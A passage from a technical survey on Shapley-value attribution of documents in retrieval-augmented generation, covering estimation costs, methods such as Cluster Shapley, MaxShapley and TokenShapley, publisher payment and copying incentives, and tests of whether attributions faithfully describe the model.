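Payment schemes often use a different $v$, because a publisher should presumably be paid for improving the answer rather than for making its exact wording more probable. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used eight Amazon reviews per question. For each coalition, GPT-4o wrote a new summary and rated how much relevant information the summary covered, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged four ratings per summary. Each coalition therefore took five calls, and the 255 nonempty coalitions took 1,275 calls and cost about $1.30 per question.

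This would have cost the search company Perplexity $520 million a month in early 2025, when it was handling 400 million queries a month. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimate that using a small Llama 3 model would reduce the cost to $8.3 million a month, about what Perplexity was earning at the time.

Studies of document value generally keep the search results fixed, so nothing replaces a document that a coalition leaves out. A real search engine would return the next document on its list. If the replacement contained the same fact, the answer would hardly change, and the missing document would have been worth little to the search company. Fixed results are appropriate for explaining an answer the model has already given. Measuring what the company would lose without a publisher requires rerunning the search for each coalition. The players would then include every document that might move up the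 list.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan recalculated their values with four, six and eight retrieved reviews and found a median rank correlation of 1.00. The rankings therefore barely depend on how many reviews the search returns, but this comparison doesn't test what happens when one review replaces another.

### Estimating document values from fewer coalitions

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) computed exact Shapley values for 200 questions with ten documents each. Half the questions came from Natural Questions and half from BioASQ, a biomedical collection. For each question, five documents were relevant, four were on topic but unhelpful, and one was irrelevant. The value function was the log-probability of the original answer. The estimator closest to the exact values was KernelSHAP, followed by ContextCite. Most methods matched the exact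 values on the top document more than 80 percent of the time.

In a second test, they searched exhaustively for the $k$ documents whose joint removal lowered $v$ the most, and measured what fraction of these documents each method ranked in its top $k$. The table shows averages on Natural Questions over three models and $k$ from 2 to 5. Choosing documents at random would score 0.35.

| Method | 32 coalitions | 64 coalitions | 100 coalitions |
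|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Permutation sampling, stopping each order early | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Exact Shapley values averaged 0.76 and leave-one-out scores averaged 0.57. Using 64 coalitions was nearly as good for this purpose as using all 1,024. Even exact values missed about a quarter of the documents, because the effect of removing several documents together depends on how much they overlap.

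Nematov and colleagues say that Shapley's axioms generally fail here because the log-probability isn't additive across documents, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. The additivity axiom, listed earlier as linearity, is about adding two value functions, and exact Shapley values satisfy it for any $v$. Overlap between documents only means that you can't predict a coalition's value by adding its members' scores.

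### Duplicates, complements and chains of facts

Two documents can be related in quite different ways and still have the same Shapley values. In these three games, $v$ is 0 without any documents:

| Relationship | $v$ with A only | $v$ with B only | $v$ with both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 each | −1 |
| Complements, each gives half the answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 each | 0 |
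| Both needed for any answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 each | 1 |

The last column is the value of both documents together minus the sum of their separate values. A search company that wanted to drop one of two sources would need this number as well as the Shapley values. Once the software has tried every coalition, it can calculate this number without extra runs.

Nematov and colleagues tested these relationships on questions about invented places and people, with 20 sets of documents for each relationship. The credit was often uneven. When two documents were near-duplicates, the one placed first scored higher, and swapping them reversed the result. Their example suggests that this happened because $v$ measured the probability of the exact wording, which gave more credit to the document the model had copied. Asked about a traditional greeting, Mistral 7B wrote "touching elbows" when the document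 with that phrase came first and "elbow-touch greeting" when the other did. A value function based on meaning would probably divide the credit more evenly.

When a question required two documents, the one that stated the final answer scored much higher, whichever order they appeared in. In one case, one document named a planet's most popular actor and the other gave that actor's salary. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods underrate the document naming the most popular actor. However, if the model needed both documents, their exact Shapley values would be equal. It seems more likely that the model, given only the salary document, guessed that the actor named there was the one in the question. The uneven scores would then accurately describe what the model did.

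Both complementary documents correctly received higher scores than the others. But the published example is weak evidence that the method credits the facts behind an answer, because the answer was only that a magic loom had two functions, without naming either.

### Cluster Shapley

Ye and Yoganarasimhan's Cluster Shapley method reduces the number of players by grouping similar documents. A language model extracts the part of each review relevant to the question, and an embedding model turns the extract into a vector. The method then groups the reviews so that no two vectors in a group are farther apart than a chosen distance. It treats each group as one player, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members.

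For a question about the quality of a game controller, Cluster Shapley sorted eight reviews into six groups, which reduced the number of nonempty coalitions from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the price and said little else had exact Shapley values of 0.59 and 0.53. Cluster Shapley gave them 0.58 each.

The full test covered 48 questions about 24 products. The average exact value was 1.08.

| Method | Share of coalitions run | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error |
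|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | under 1% | 0.33 | 158% |
| Split by search relevance | under 1% | 0.34 | 32% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.70 | 2% | 0.23 | 26% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.20 | 60% | 0.09 | 12% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.01 | 77% | 0.04 | 7% |

The 158 percent error makes equal splitting look worse than it is, since its absolute error is about the same as that of splitting by relevance. Reviews with exact values near zero inflate the percentage. In the controller example, a review that mostly praises the fast shipping has an exact value of 0.17, but an equal split gives it 1.13.

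In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's tests, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling had absolute errors above 0.4 when only a few coalitions were run, so an equal split would have been more accurate. Cluster Shapley's advantage over them disappeared beyond about 150 coalitions. KernelSHAP did much better in Nematov and colleagues' tests, but those compared rankings rather than amounts and didn't depend on a judge's ratings. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also added a LASSO-type penalty to KernelSHAP, which can move its estimates away from the Shapley values.

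Grouping introduces an error even when the documents in a group are identical. In the contract game, grouping the two copies of the signing date gives each copy 1/4 instead of 1/6, as the Owen value did when they shared a document. The group's total is too high because the calculation no longer treats the copies as substitutes for each other.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan call this kind of error *coarsening bias*. They prove that a document's total error is at most this bias plus any sampling error in its group's value, divided by the size of the group. To measure the bias, a platform would have to compute exact values for some questions. With many groups, it could sample permutations of the groups instead of running every coalition. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tried this with 30 documents, but on simulated values rather than real summaries.

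### MaxShapley

Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, doesn't remove any documents. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each document supports each point. If $u_{ij}$ is document $i$'s support for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the point's weight, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S)=\sum_j w_j \max_{i\in S} u_{ij}.$$

Each key point therefore counts only as much as the best support for it in the coalition.

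Because Shapley values are linear, the software can solve each key point as a separate game and add up the results. Suppose three documents support a point with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three cover the first 0.2, so each gets a third of it, or 0.067. Only the second and third cover the next 0.3, so they get 0.15 each. Only the third covers the last 0.4, so it gets all of it. The Shapley values are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617, which add up to 0.9.

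This gives exact Shapley values because in a random order, the credit for each stretch of support goes to the first document to arrive that covers it. All the documents that cover it are equally likely to be first. With $m$ documents sorted from lowest to highest support and $u_0=0$, the value of the document in position $r$ is

$$\phi_r=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\frac{u_\ell-u_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}.$$

For ten documents and five key points, the method needs 50 support ratings, which a model can produce in a few batches, instead of 1,024 new answers and their ratings.

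Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, with six documents per question. Two annotators had marked which documents were relevant. On MuSiQue, with GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, MaxShapley's top documents had a Jaccard index of 0.88 with the relevant ones (the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either). MaxShapley used 5.4 percent of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from judged answers. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

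Its rankings had a correlation above 0.5 with those from the exact values on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only a moderate one on MS MARCO. KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match these correlations on the first two datasets, and four times as many on MS MARCO. On the full MuSiQue set of 2,417 questions, which includes longer chains of reasoning, the average Jaccard index was lower, though still above 0.70. Neither the rank correlation nor the Jaccard index tests the size of each document's share, which would determine the payments.

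The shares also depend on how the model splits the answer. Suppose the model treats "3 July", the answer to the contract question, as one key point. No passage states that date, so each might get a support score of 0.3. A, B and C would then split the point's value of 0.3 equally, getting 0.1 each, although the date can't be worked out without A. If the model instead lists the thirty-day rule and the signing date as separate points with equal weights, and the passages fully support them, A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each. Patel and colleagues' prompt asks for the pieces of information behind the answer, which should produce the second result if the model follows it.

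### Errors by the judge

Patel and colleagues rate small claims rather than whole answers because ratings of whole answers can be erratic. In their example, two answers describe a writer as a memoirist in nearly the same words, but the judge gave one 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The higher-scoring answer came from a prompt with one additional document, which was irrelevant, so that document would get a marginal contribution of 0.7 when added to the coalition of documents in the other prompt. Averaging several ratings, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan do, reduces random noise but doesn't correct an error that is the same every time.

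Support ratings can also depend on the order of the documents. In a test on 30 MuSiQue questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku, MaxShapley's Jaccard index was 0.12 higher when the relevant documents came first than when the order was random. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the documents before each call. This prevents any publisher from consistently benefiting from its position, but an individual payment could still depend on the shuffle.

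### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also computes exact Shapley values for a simpler game, but with the documents' tokens as players. It replaces the language model with a predictor that looks for similar contexts. For every document token, the predictor stores an embedding of the text just before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it embeds the question and the answer so far, finds the nearest stored embeddings, and takes a vote among the tokens that followed those contexts, weighted by closeness. The value function is 1 if the vote picks the actual answer token and 0 otherwise.

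An existing algorithm computes the exact Shapley values of this game in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, without rerunning the language model. On two benchmarks for finding the source of particular words in an answer, TokenShapley was 11 to 23 percent more accurate than earlier methods.

In this game, a document token can raise $v$ only if it is identical to the answer token. If the contract passages contain "3 June" and "thirty days" and the answer is "3 July", no token can get a positive score for "July". The method is therefore suited to tracing names and numbers the model copied, but not conclusions it worked out. Its scores are exact for the predictor, which may rely on different text than the language model did.

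### Search rank and influence

Splitting payments by search relevance would be reasonable if the model relied most on the documents that the search engine ranked highest. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true with two retrieval models, three language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and three sets of questions. Each prompt contained ten short passages. They kept the original answer fixed and estimated how much each passage affected the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

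The estimator fits KernelSHAP to 200 random subsets of the same coalition results and averages the fits, so it needs no more model runs than a single fit. In a test with five documents, the average was closer to the exact Shapley values. For ten documents, the rule allows at most 100 coalitions.

The top search result was not among the three most influential passages for 16 to 77.5 percent of questions. If the two rankings were unrelated, that share would be 70 percent. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it was 72 to 77.5 percent for Llama and Qwen models, so search rank gave no useful information about influence. The models may have already known some of these facts, in which case no passage would have had much effect and the influence ranking would be mostly noise.

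Most documents had little influence, but a few stood out. When Randl and colleagues shuffled the passages, the models showed no general preference for early ones. The preference for the first duplicate that Nematov and colleagues found may therefore arise mainly when two documents contain the same fact and the model can copy either.

Influence scores can also improve the retriever. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) estimates each passage's usefulness by altering the context, then trains the retriever on those estimates.

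### Paying for support or for influence

MaxShapley's scores are corroborative, because they measure how well a document supports the answer rather than how much it influenced the model. In the earlier Canberra example, MaxShapley would give the passage full credit, even though the passage's Shapley value for the log-probability of the answer is only 0.04.

After the retrieval system *MegaMem* (2026) finalizes an answer, a separate module keeps only the sources that directly support the answer's claims. This reduced the average number of listed sources from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the answers. A shorter list makes an answer easier to check, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without those sources.

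Publishers might reasonably want payment for support, since otherwise a company could train its model on their facts and then repeat them without paying. A company deciding which licenses to renew would care more about influence, because support scores could lead it to keep paying for documents that its model can now answer without.

### Copying

Shapley payments can reward a publisher for duplicating its pages. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that they discourage duplicate content because each copy earns less, but publishers care about their total income. Suppose two publishers each have a page that fully answers a question, so each earns half the money. If one adds a copy of its page and the search engine retrieves it, all three pages earn 1/3, and that publisher's income rises to 2/3. Cluster Shapley doesn't prevent this, because it would put the three pages in one group and divide the money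 equally among them.

An owner can earn even more by copying someone else's page. Suppose the contract prompt contains only page A, which has the thirty-day rule, and page B, which has the signing date. The pages have different owners, who each earn 1/2. A's owner then copies the date from B onto a new page, C.

| Payment rule | A's owner | B's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
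| Shapley values, pages as players | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Cluster Shapley, or MaxShapley with two key points | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values, owners as players | 1 | 0 |

Treating each owner as one player would solve the problem in the first example, where the two publishers would go back to earning half each. In this example it makes things worse, because A's owner now has everything the model needs and B's owner adds nothing to any coalition. To protect B's owner, the platform would have to find out who published the date first and remove the copy before calculating anything. Treating owners as players also requires the platform to recognize when one owner is using several names.

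Ye and Yoganarasimhan expect gaming to be difficult because search companies keep their retrieval methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder to predict which pages will be retrieved, but a publisher that copies a page already appearing in answers has a good idea of what kind of page the search engine retrieves.

Removing every repeated fact would be unfair to independent sources that confirm one another. MaxShapley doesn't increase a key point's value when a second document supports it. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which each extra source adds a fraction of the point's original value. If that fraction is 1/2, a point originally worth 1 is worth 1.5 when two sources fully support it, and each earns 0.75. If one source adds a copy of its document, the point is worth 2 and each of the three documents earns 0.67. The copier's total rises to 1.33, while the other source's falls to 0.67.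 They warn that a platform may need to remove duplicates or cap the bonus before using this variant.

### From scores to payments

In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's scheme, the platform sets aside a fixed share of the revenue from each query and divides it in proportion to the documents' Shapley values. For subscriptions, it divides the money in proportion to the documents' average values over a sample of queries. Ye and Yoganarasimhan cite ProRata.AI, which shares half its revenue with its sources but doesn't publish its scoring formula. Patel and colleagues suggest that a search company could also use the scores as probabilities for choosing which publisher's advertisement to show.

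Shapley values can be negative, because some documents make the answer worse. Under proportional payment, the owner of such a document would owe the platform money. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest removing the document from the results for that query. The platform would then have to recalculate the other documents' values, because those values also depended on coalitions that included the removed document.

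The scores also don't reflect what a document cost to produce. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that reporting from a war zone can cost much more than covering a local film screening, but if the two articles improve their answers equally, they get the same score.

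## Checking whether cheap attributions describe the model

Paying publishers, deleting passages and finding the cause of a wrong answer all require accurate scores, but in different senses. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for at least three properties:

- *Accurate estimation*: the scores match the exact Shapley values of the chosen game.
- *Accurate prediction*: the scores, added up, predict what the model does on masks that played no part in computing them.
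- *Accurate explanation*: the scores identify the text that the model used when it wrote the original answer.

A method can have one of these properties without the others.

### Exact Shapley values as predictors

To predict the model's output with Shapley values, start from $v(\emptyset)$ and add the values of the players that are present. In the contract game, $v(\emptyset)$ is 0 and the values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C:

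| Coalition | $v$ | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2/3 | 16/36 |
| B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| AB | 1 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| AC | 1 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| BC | 0 | 1/3 | 4/36 |
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 2/3. The squared differences between $v$ and its mean of 3/8 add up to 15/8, so

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{2/3}{15/8} = 0.64.$$

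The best linear fit reaches 0.73. (The earlier figure of 0.71 for the Shapley values used whatever constant fitted best, whereas here the constant is $v(\emptyset)$.)

Exact Shapley values can even have a negative R-squared. Suppose a prompt contains $m$ copies of an instruction and any one of them is enough to produce the answer, so each copy's Shapley value is $1/m$. R-squared is 0.33 with two copies, −0.90 with three and −7.9 with five. The average Shapley prediction over all masks is always halfway between $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$, which is 0.5 here. With five copies, the model gives the answer for 31 of the 32 masks, so the actual average is 0.97. Because $v$ hardly varies across masks, the denominator of R-squared is tiny, and this error in the average lowers R-squared sharply. Keeping the five Shapley values but choosing the best intercept raises R-squared to −0.62, and the best linear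 fit reaches only 0.16.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a LASSO rather than with SHAP because SHAP can have an R-squared below zero. They relied on tests by Kang and colleagues, in which KernelSHAP's average R-squared on film reviews fell from 0.62 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to −17.31 for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words. Banzhaf values still had an R-squared of 0.59 on the longest reviews.

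Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the total rather than to predict masked outputs. That is a fair defense of Shapley values for dividing credit, but it is also a good reason not to use them to predict what the model will do when half the prompt is missing.

Some of the average R-squared of −17.31 may come from KernelSHAP's sampling errors rather than from the exact Shapley values. These errors add up across words, so in a 1,500-word review, an independent error of 0.05 in each score would shift a typical prediction by about 1. R-squared also has no lower limit, so a few badly predicted reviews can dominate the average for a group of 20.

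Good predictions don't guarantee accurate Shapley values either, as the earlier example of 20 copies showed.

Scores that add up to the right total are only weak evidence that they describe the model, because splitting the total equally would also pass that check. Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces many such disagreements to the methods' different assumptions.

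### Finding out what the model used

Suppose the model took the signing date from passage B and would have used C only if B had been missing. The value function would be the same if the model had used only C when both were present, or had combined the two. B and C therefore get 1/6 each in all three cases. Even exact Shapley values and perfect predictions for all eight masks can't show which copy the model used.

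A different intervention might show whether the model used B. One option is the substitution test from the Canberra example, which changes the date in B to 4 June and leaves C alone, although the contradiction may itself affect how the model reads the prompt. Another is to remove B's content while holding the attention weights at their original values, so that the model can't shift its attention to C. Huang and Chan (2026) call this *fixed routing* in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, and treat it as a separate test from ordinary removal, in which the model recomputes its attention.

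Scores can also be right about the size of an effect but wrong about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for 116 of a language model's internal features by changing the features at the last token. With a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the features' importance but −0.05 with the direction of their effects. The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.10 with importance and 0.41 with direction. Changing the features at every token weakened the agreement on importance, probably because the scores described only the last token.

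*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. Someone checking an existing chat model can measure how well the scores predict the effects, but usually can't verify what the training covered. Deleting a whole search result probably meets the training requirement, since such models are used with varying numbers of documents, but filling a prompt with unknown-word tokens probably doesn't.

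*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to removal tests for language models in general, because a model may ignore the prompt and answer from memory, and because synthetic replacement text may contain patterns that the model exploits. When a model answers from memory, low scores can be correct but hard to interpret, as in the Canberra example. Running the model without any passages shows how much it can answer from memory.

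*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this by training models on some of the relevant text and comparing each method's rankings for the original and trained models, mainly at the top of the list. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 for ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM. A model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage containing it, so scores that describe the model's behavior should change. The study nevertheless counts the low overlap as a failure because the passages still support the answer. A clearer problem for users is that the scores could not reliably separate passages the model had trained on from new ones, so a reader can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or already known.

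### Searching for a hidden password

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution on long prompts. They hid a made-up password in unrelated text, asked the model for it, and checked that the answer was correct. Their measure, the *hit ratio*, is the share of the total score that a method gives to the system prompt, the sentence with the password, and the question.

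The table shows results for Mistral 7B. ABO is the paper's own method, which learns how much to increase the attention on each token to make the answer more probable. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
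|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

The hit ratios that Zhang and colleagues report fall steeply on long prompts because the amount of unrelated text grows. They conclude that existing methods collapse on such prompts, and a user who adds up the scores would get a badly misleading picture of where the answer came from. But per token, every method in the table separates relevant from irrelevant text better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000, so the lower hit ratios don't show that the rankings got worse.

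The test also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect on the answer, without removing any of it to check. A method could reach a hit ratio of 100 percent without finding the password by giving its entire score to the question.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With Qwen3-14B, deleting half the tokens left accuracy at 81.2 percent for AT2 and 81.7 percent for ABO. With 95 percent deleted, accuracy fell to 36.2 percent for AT2 and 51.2 percent for ABO. AT2's scores were therefore good enough for moderate pruning, despite its low hit ratios in the password test. The pruning test did not include TokenSHAP.

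### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests keep each token in the prompt with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (January 2026) point out that a method with higher scores overall then keeps more words, so it can do better just because more of the prompt remains. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on a measure of how well the remaining words preserved the model's output, and six established methods got between 0.03 and 0.09.

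Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

For example, two tokens with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 stay with an average probability of 0.45. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average to 0.6 without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

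After the correction, all the established methods beat random scores on average at preserving the output, for both Llama and Mistral. Results were less clear on a second measure, how much the output changes when high-scoring words are removed. Three of the seven established methods did worse than random scores on one model, and two did on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both.

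Much of the result on the first of these models comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Scores for this measure went up to 2.4 on BoolQ but stayed below 0.9 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall from first place to fourth, and two of the three methods that did worse than random scores would rank at the top.

The methods beat random scores mainly when $\pi$ was above one half, meaning that more than half the words were kept for the first measure or removed for the second. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. They didn't test Shapley estimators, but the same bias could affect a comparison of Shapley methods if each removed a different amount of text.

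### Grades for interpretation methods

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, November 2026) proposes a broader evaluation called TRUST. It grades methods on whether they accurately describe a sufficiently good model for a relevant task, whether experts can review their results, whether the results are stable and unambiguous, whether they hold across many datasets, and whether they lead to predictions that new experiments confirm.

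SPEX got "Partial" for task foundations, expert review and range of datasets, and "Unaddressed" for stability and new experiments. It predicts masked outputs better than methods that don't model interactions, but Sanchez and Yu note that complex interactions between words are hard to interpret and that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets.

For comparison, iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions in biological data, received the top grade, "Robust", in three areas. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that one version of the method had suggested.

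These grades are judgments rather than measurements, and Yu helped develop both methods. The framework also grew out of work on iterative random forests, so that method's high grades are not surprising. SPEX's grade for new experiments seems a little harsh. Kang and colleagues acted on one of its results by removing the final sentence of the trolley problem, and accuracy rose, though they didn't turn the result into a general way to improve the model.

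### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Sanchez and Yu also criticize the comparison between SPEX and the human annotations in HotpotQA. Annotators marked a list of sentences, which can't confirm how those sentences work together in the model. For each of the top ten interactions, Kang and colleagues measured the fraction of its sentences that annotators had marked, then averaged these fractions. This measure doesn't depend on whether an interaction makes the answer more or less likely.

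Matching the annotations would not prove faithfulness even with a better measure, because annotators mark what a person needs to answer the question, without observing the model. A search engine that ranks sentences by similarity to the question could match their choices well without running the model. If the model answered from memory, or from a misleading clue elsewhere in the prompt, faithful scores should differ from the annotations. Jevidence, for example, was trained to predict leave-one-out scores, but it matched the annotations more often than those scores did.

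Prompts that the model gets wrong are more informative than prompts it gets right. If a method still highlights the evidence for the correct answer, it may be describing the text rather than the model. Another check is to compare two models that answer the same prompt differently, because their attribution scores should usually differ too.

### A procedure for checking a method

Before using a fast method on long prompts, someone can test it on games small enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. The procedure below does this, then tests the method on full-length prompts.

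A fast method can be checked against exact Shapley values by **enumerating a small game**. Merging the prompt into at most 12 players along paragraph or document boundaries leaves at most 4,096 coalitions, few enough to run the model on all of them. For the 10,000-token prompt and the 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about two GPU-hours, or 20 minutes with prefix caching and sorted masks. The fast method should run on the same merged players, because adding up its sentence scores would compare two different games.

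The 4,096 results are enough to compute the exact Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores without running the model again. Rank correlation with each set of exact scores tests the fast method's rankings, and the average and largest errors test its values. Repeating the fast method with different random seeds and more masks shows whether these results depend on the seed or the number of masks.

If the errors shrink as the number of masks grows, the main problem is sampling noise. If the scores converge to the Banzhaf or leave-one-out values, the method is estimating something other than the Shapley value, and more masks won't help. If the ranking is right but the values are wrong, the scores may be good enough for choosing passages to read but not for dividing payments.

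A method that works with 12 players may not work with 400. A regression on 32 masks has almost three observations per player in the smaller game, but only one for every 12 or 13 players in the larger one. The next test should therefore include the full-length prompt.

Attributions can be checked by using them to predict the model's output on unseen masks that remove about 10, 50 and 90 percent of the players. One hundred masks at each rate take about nine GPU-minutes for the 400-sentence prompt. Uniformly random masks alone would rarely test the removal of very few or very many players. Even with 12 players, only 0.3 percent of such masks remove one player or none.

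An evaluation should report the average error as well as R-squared, since R-squared can be very low when the output hardly varies. It should calculate R-squared both with the method's own constant and with the best constant. A large gap between the two means the scores get the overall level wrong but may still capture differences between masks. The evaluation should also include random scores and an equal split as baselines, and remove the same amount of text for every method.

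If predictions are good at 50 percent removal but poor at 10 percent, the scores are unreliable for deciding whether to delete a single passage. If they are good at 10 percent but poor at 90 percent, the method has probably missed duplicated evidence or how the model behaves with little context. In the small game, the best linear fit to all 4,096 results provides a baseline for these errors. If that fit also predicts poorly, interactions are the likely cause, and no set of additive scores will predict well.

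**Plant passages with known relationships.** Invent a fact that the model can't know. In one version of the prompt, state it in two passages with different wording. In another, split it so that the model needs both passages. Run the model with each passage alone, with both and with neither, to confirm that it behaves as intended. If $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the results should be:

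| Planted pair | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores | Keep only one | Remove only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1/2 each | 0 each | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Both needed | 1/2 each | 1 each | Answer lost | Answer lost |

If both duplicates score near zero, the method behaves like leave-one-out or has discarded them in a search. If one duplicate gets nearly all the credit, swapping their positions can help identify the cause. If the credit moves with the position, the model's output may actually depend on position. When Zhang and colleagues gave models three contradictory passwords, the models consistently answered with the first. If the credit doesn't follow the position, comparing the exact values can help show whether the model is responding to the wording or the method is selecting a copy arbitrarily. If two passages that are needed together both score near zero,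 the method probably tests passages one at a time or uses too few masks that keep both. If irrelevant passages get substantial scores, the cause may be sampling noise or attention that has no effect on the answer.

The measures in the last two columns of the table can also be used for prompts where the exact values are unknown. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* measures the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model sees only the top-ranked passages, and the share lost when those passages are removed. For the single top passage on Llama 3 8B, these shares were 0.46 and 0.06 for TokenShapley, as one would expect if other passages contained the same information, and 0.50 and 0.75 for TracLLM. Small differences may not mean much, because all the Llama figures for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, up to rounding. This suggests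 that the context improved accuracy by only a small amount, which the measure divides into eight steps.

**A second round should use a different removal method.** If the first round deleted text, the second can replace it with a placeholder of the same length or block attention to it. Placeholders keep every prompt at full length, so this round takes about four GPU-hours, or 40 minutes with caching. It is best to compare the exact Shapley values from the two rounds before comparing the fast method's scores.

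If the exact rankings differ between removal methods, the result depends on the method used. Scores computed by deleting text, for example, then support a claim about the effect of deleting it, but not a general claim about its importance. If the exact rankings agree but the fast method's rankings don't, the error probably comes from the fast method. If only the totals differ, it makes sense to check the empty prompt first, because a placeholder can change the model's answer even when no passage remains. That changes $v(\emptyset)$ and so the total credit to be divided.
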